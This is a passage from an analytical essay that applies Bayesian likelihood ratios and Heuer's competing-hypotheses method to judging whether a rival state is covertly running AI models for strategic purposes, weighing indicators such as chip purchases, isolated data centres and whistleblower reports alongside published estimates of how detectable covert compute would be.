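Evidence is diagnostic if it helps an analyst choose between explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which is based on articles for CIA analysts, gives the example of a patient's temperature. A fever is good evidence that someone is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause fever.

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and drops evidence that fits them all equally well. His example, with invented evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein was worthless as evidence, because he might say the same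 thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were useful, because they were more likely if he was planning to retaliate.

Heuer worried that analysts tend to start with a favourite explanation, find plenty of evidence that fits it and stop looking. An indicator list of the kind Grabo described gives some protection, because analysts choose the signs before they have a particular case to argue. But a sign on the list can still be useless if it fits competing explanations equally well. For example, a state would need a lot of chips to run a million agents, but a company would also need a lot to run a popular chatbot.

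Data centre cooling is an example with measured frequencies, although it only helps an analyst judge whether a building is a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. If every data centre of that size had a tower, a tower would be about 33 times as likely on one of them as on another small building. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of commercial buildings have, so these units would be only about 2.3 times as likely there as on commercial buildings in general.

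### What a common sign and a rare sign are worth

That ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update an estimate:

likelihood ratio = probability of the sign with strategic use ÷ probability without it

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 5 to 95, that a rival is using inference strategically as well as to serve customers. The table compares two signs, using invented probabilities.

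| Sign | Probability with strategic use | Probability with commercial growth only | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General build-up | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Rarer sign | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 34% | 3.7% |

A build-up raises the analyst's estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, even though it is almost certain if the rival has a strategic use. The analyst would need 43 independent signs of that strength to reach 34%. The rarer sign would be enough to reach 34% on its own, even though it would fail to appear in 70% of cases where the rival has a strategic use.

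With these numbers, the absence of a build-up halves the estimate, so it is more informative than the presence of one. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they should be seeing but aren't. However, 0.95 is probably too high, since an operator can reassign chips it already has. If a build-up is no more likely with a strategic use than without one, neither its presence nor its absence should change the estimate.

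The result also depends on the starting estimate. After seeing the rarer sign, an analyst who started at 1% would reach 9%, and one who started at 20% would reach 71%. These are estimates of the chance of strategic use, not of a capability jump. If one strategic use in four led to a jump, a 34% chance of strategic use would imply a 9% chance of a jump by this route.

For a measurement, the likelihood ratio depends on the error. In the earlier example of subtracting known uses from capacity, the residual was 800 EFLOP/s, with a standard error of about 720, and the analyst was looking for a strategic use of 50. If the errors follow a bell curve and the residual would average zero without that use:

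likelihood ratio = exp[(use × residual − use² ÷ 2) ÷ error²]

= exp[(50 × 800 − 1,250) ÷ 520,000] ≈ 1.08

A large unexplained residual thus raises the estimate only from 5% to 5.4%. Idle chips and unreported research would produce a residual even without a capability jump, so the true likelihood ratio is closer to 1. With a standard error of 25 EFLOP/s, a residual of just 50 EFLOP/s would give a likelihood ratio of 7.4 and raise the estimate to 28%.

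### Where would the probabilities come from?

Analysts could estimate how often a sign appears in ordinary commercial growth by watching companies they are confident have no strategic programme, but there may be too few such companies to show that a sign is rare. If a sign never appeared at 20 of them, its true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If the sign had a probability of 0.30 under strategic use, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 2.2. Showing that the true rate was no more than about 3% would take 99 companies without a single case, and there may not be that many large AI operators in the world.

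The probability under strategic use is even harder to estimate, because no publicly known capability came from a secret state programme. It also depends on the rival's precautions. If concealment reduced the rarer sign's probability from 0.30 to 0.06, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and seeing the sign would raise the estimate to only 9.5%.

### Watching many sites

A sign that is rare at any one site can still appear at many sites across a country. Suppose a rival has 500 data centres, exactly one of which has a strategic use, and each ordinary site has a 3% chance of showing the sign. The analyst should expect 15 false alarms, while the strategic site has only a 30% chance of showing the sign. A site that shows it therefore has about a 2% chance of being the strategic one. If the analyst thinks there is only a 5% chance that a strategic site exists, that figure falls to about 0.1%.

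At least one alarm somewhere in the country is practically certain in either case, so learning only that some site has shown the sign provides almost no evidence. To have a 95% chance of no false alarms across 500 sites, the false-alarm rate at each site would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

The problem is worse for small sites, which are enough for many strategic uses. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents. A 3% false-alarm rate would flag 300 to 900 of them. An analyst who searched smaller commercial buildings for cooling towers would find about 30,000 for every million buildings, although the tall ground-level arrays that serve a 10-megawatt site are presumably much rarer.

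Repeated checks of one site also multiply false alarms, which is why Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's five-minute windows into one test. Suppose a detector flags a disguised training run in 5% of windows and gives a false alarm in 1%. If the windows are independent, at least one alarm in a day is nearly certain with the run and 94% likely without it, a ratio of 1.06, the same as for the general build-up. The number of alarms is much better evidence, because the analyst should expect about 14 a day with the run and 3 without it.

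With many sites, the analyst can use an easily checked sign to decide where to look more closely. A second, independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability for a flagged site from 2% to about 50%.

### The indicators compared

The table rates eight possible indicators. Entries marked J are judgements, not measured or calculated figures. Lead time is how long before the strategic use an indicator could appear.

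| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Lead time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total capacity | 1.0–1.1 (J) | About a year, for new sites | Satellite images, permits, chip counts |
| Purchases of inference chips | 1.0–1.2 (J) | Months (J) | Sales and customs records |
| Growth in tokens | About 1 (J) | None (J) | Public figures |
| Unexplained residual | At most 1.08 in the example above | None (J) | Estimates of capacity and of all known uses |
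| Restrictions on customers | 1–2 (J) | Days or weeks at most (J) | Public reports |
| Military or secure site | 2–5 (J) | About a year, if newly built | Satellite images, land and procurement records |
| Unusual outputs | 10 or more (J) | None | Victims' records or published results |
| Human reporting | 2–20, depending on the source (J) | Possibly months (J) | Employees, officials or intercepted messages |

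The physical signs that appear early are weak evidence. Unusual outputs, such as a new kind of cyberattack or a proof that nobody else could find, are strong evidence because they have few other explanations, but by the time they appear, the rival already has the capability. The ratio of 10 also applies only to whether somebody has the capability, not to who has it. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the security records didn't show whose model was responsible.

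For a secure site, the ratio is modest because armed forces also use computers for logistics and administration, and companies protect valuable models from theft.

Human reporting is the only indicator in the table that could be both early and strong. The leaks about OpenAI's Q* came ten months before o1's release, although they were partly unreliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. These sources can also make an analyst more confident that a secret project doesn't exist, which satellite images can't do for a project run inside a commercial data centre.

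Governments can encourage such reports. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Those hiding a capability jump could respond by letting fewer people know about it. Rewards may also attract false reports. If false reports became ten times as common while true reports only doubled, a ratio of 10 would fall to 2.

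### When can an analyst combine signs?

If two signs are independent under each explanation, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios. A chip order found in customs records and a report from an employee who knew nothing about the order might be independent in this way. Two signs with ratios of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100, which raises an estimate from 5% to 84%.

More often, the signs have a common cause. A new data centre brings orders for chips, cooling equipment and a grid connection, so an analyst who counts these as three signs has seen only one construction project. If each sign had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying the three would give 3.4, when the correct combined ratio would be close to 1.5.

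The correct method is to estimate how likely the second sign is once the first has appeared, both with and without a strategic use. Suppose a company restricts its customers, which is twice as likely with a strategic use as without one, and the rental price of chips then rises. A shortage of chips causes both. If the price rise, given the restriction, has a probability of 0.85 with a strategic use and 0.80 without one, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.06, for a combined ratio of about 2.1. An analyst who gave the price rise a ratio of 2 as well would get 4.

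Common causes also affect how much finding nothing should reassure an analyst. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods in what they call a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each method covers the weaknesses of others. If three independent methods each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But an operator who spreads the work over small sites makes satellite images, aerial photographs and power monitoring all less effective. All three could then fail for the same reason, and the combined miss rate could be close to that of the best single method.

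Deception can have the same effect. Token counts, revenue and the official explanation for a service restriction all come from the operator or its government, so one decision to mislead could distort all three. Heuer suggests noting beside each piece of evidence how easily the other side could hide or fake it. He also warns analysts not to rule out deception just because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception shouldn't leave obvious traces.

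### When would a build-up itself be diagnostic?

A build-up would be strong evidence of a capability jump if commercial growth could hardly ever cause such a build-up. The classic example of a sign with almost no other explanation is the radioactive particles that American and British weather aircraft collected on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Some senior American officials still doubted the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw other intelligence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The essay predicts no equivalent of those filters when the first superintelligence appears.

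The nearest equivalent for inference might be a large site that runs at high power for months, with no customers and no network links to users. A commercial site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would receive roughly 180 to 2,800 gigabytes of text an hour by the earlier estimates, so an intelligence service able to monitor the site's cables could probably notice the lack of traffic. If 20% of strategic programmes built such a site and only 1% of rivals without a programme had one, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the analyst's estimate would rise from 5% to 51%.

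The 1% could easily be too low, because the site might be training a model, running scientific simulations or processing a government's tax records. If 5% of rivals without a strategic programme had an isolated site, the ratio would be 4 and the estimate 17%. Training would be less likely if the links between chips were too slow for large training runs, or if the site's power record lacked the pulses that training produces. To rule out ordinary government work, the analyst would need evidence about the people or data involved.

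Isolation makes theft and leaks harder, but the operator loses the cover of commercial traffic. A government might accept that if it feared hackers more than foreign analysts, especially if the model had access to classified information. A government that mainly wanted to avoid notice would run its agents in a commercial data centre.

An analyst could also learn something from the size of a build-up. If capacity grew far beyond what customers, investors and known public projects could pay for, commercial demand would no longer explain it. The small strategic uses would never produce such a gap, so this test mainly helps detect large ones, such as continuous video surveillance of a whole country.

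### Published odds of catching a covert project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made some of the most explicit estimates for its "AI 2040: Plan A" scenario, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

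The missing 1.5% could still do a lot of inference. It would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, more than nine times the higher estimate of the compute needed to run Anthropic's 30,000 research agents. The discussion under *Additional Research for Plan A* includes a more detailed estimate from the group's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. That would be enough to run a million research agents, even on the higher estimate. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

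A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently a member of the group, estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would develop AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The other 90% includes projects that stay hidden but don't succeed in time, so it isn't the chance of detection. The commenter expects a covert project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. A state using a finished model wouldn't face the same delay, because it would already have the capability.

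The Plan A estimates account for some inference. The comment assumes that monitoring would make it very hard for a covert project to use legally deployed models for AI research without being noticed. But this monitoring would take place in data centres open to inspectors, so the 10% is weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could detect without an agreement.

*How to Catch a GPU* is more relevant to dispersed inference because it considers how detection changes with the size of a site. It cites an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. It concludes that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out. The lower limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.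 These findings apply to inference as well as training, but they don't address whether work can be hidden inside a known building.

The same paper shows how much Plan A depends on cooperation. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to their owners. With more work, researchers could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million (about 5% of the total) would remain unaccounted for.

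Other published judgements concern training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it "highly unlikely" that a training operation spread over many sites could stay secret under the international agreement it proposes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites that could run training on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that no single detection method is enough, but several together would make evasion much harder. The main obstacle to training there is the hands-on maintenance that large runs need. This would presumably be less of a problem for inference, since a failed chip interrupts only the requests on its own group of chips.

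None of these estimates gives the odds of noticing, without inspections, a finished model that runs on a small share of the chips at many ordinary commercial sites. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. Until agencies have tested such methods on known cases, an analyst has no measured detection rate for dispersed inference and should treat a failure to find any as weak evidence that there is none.
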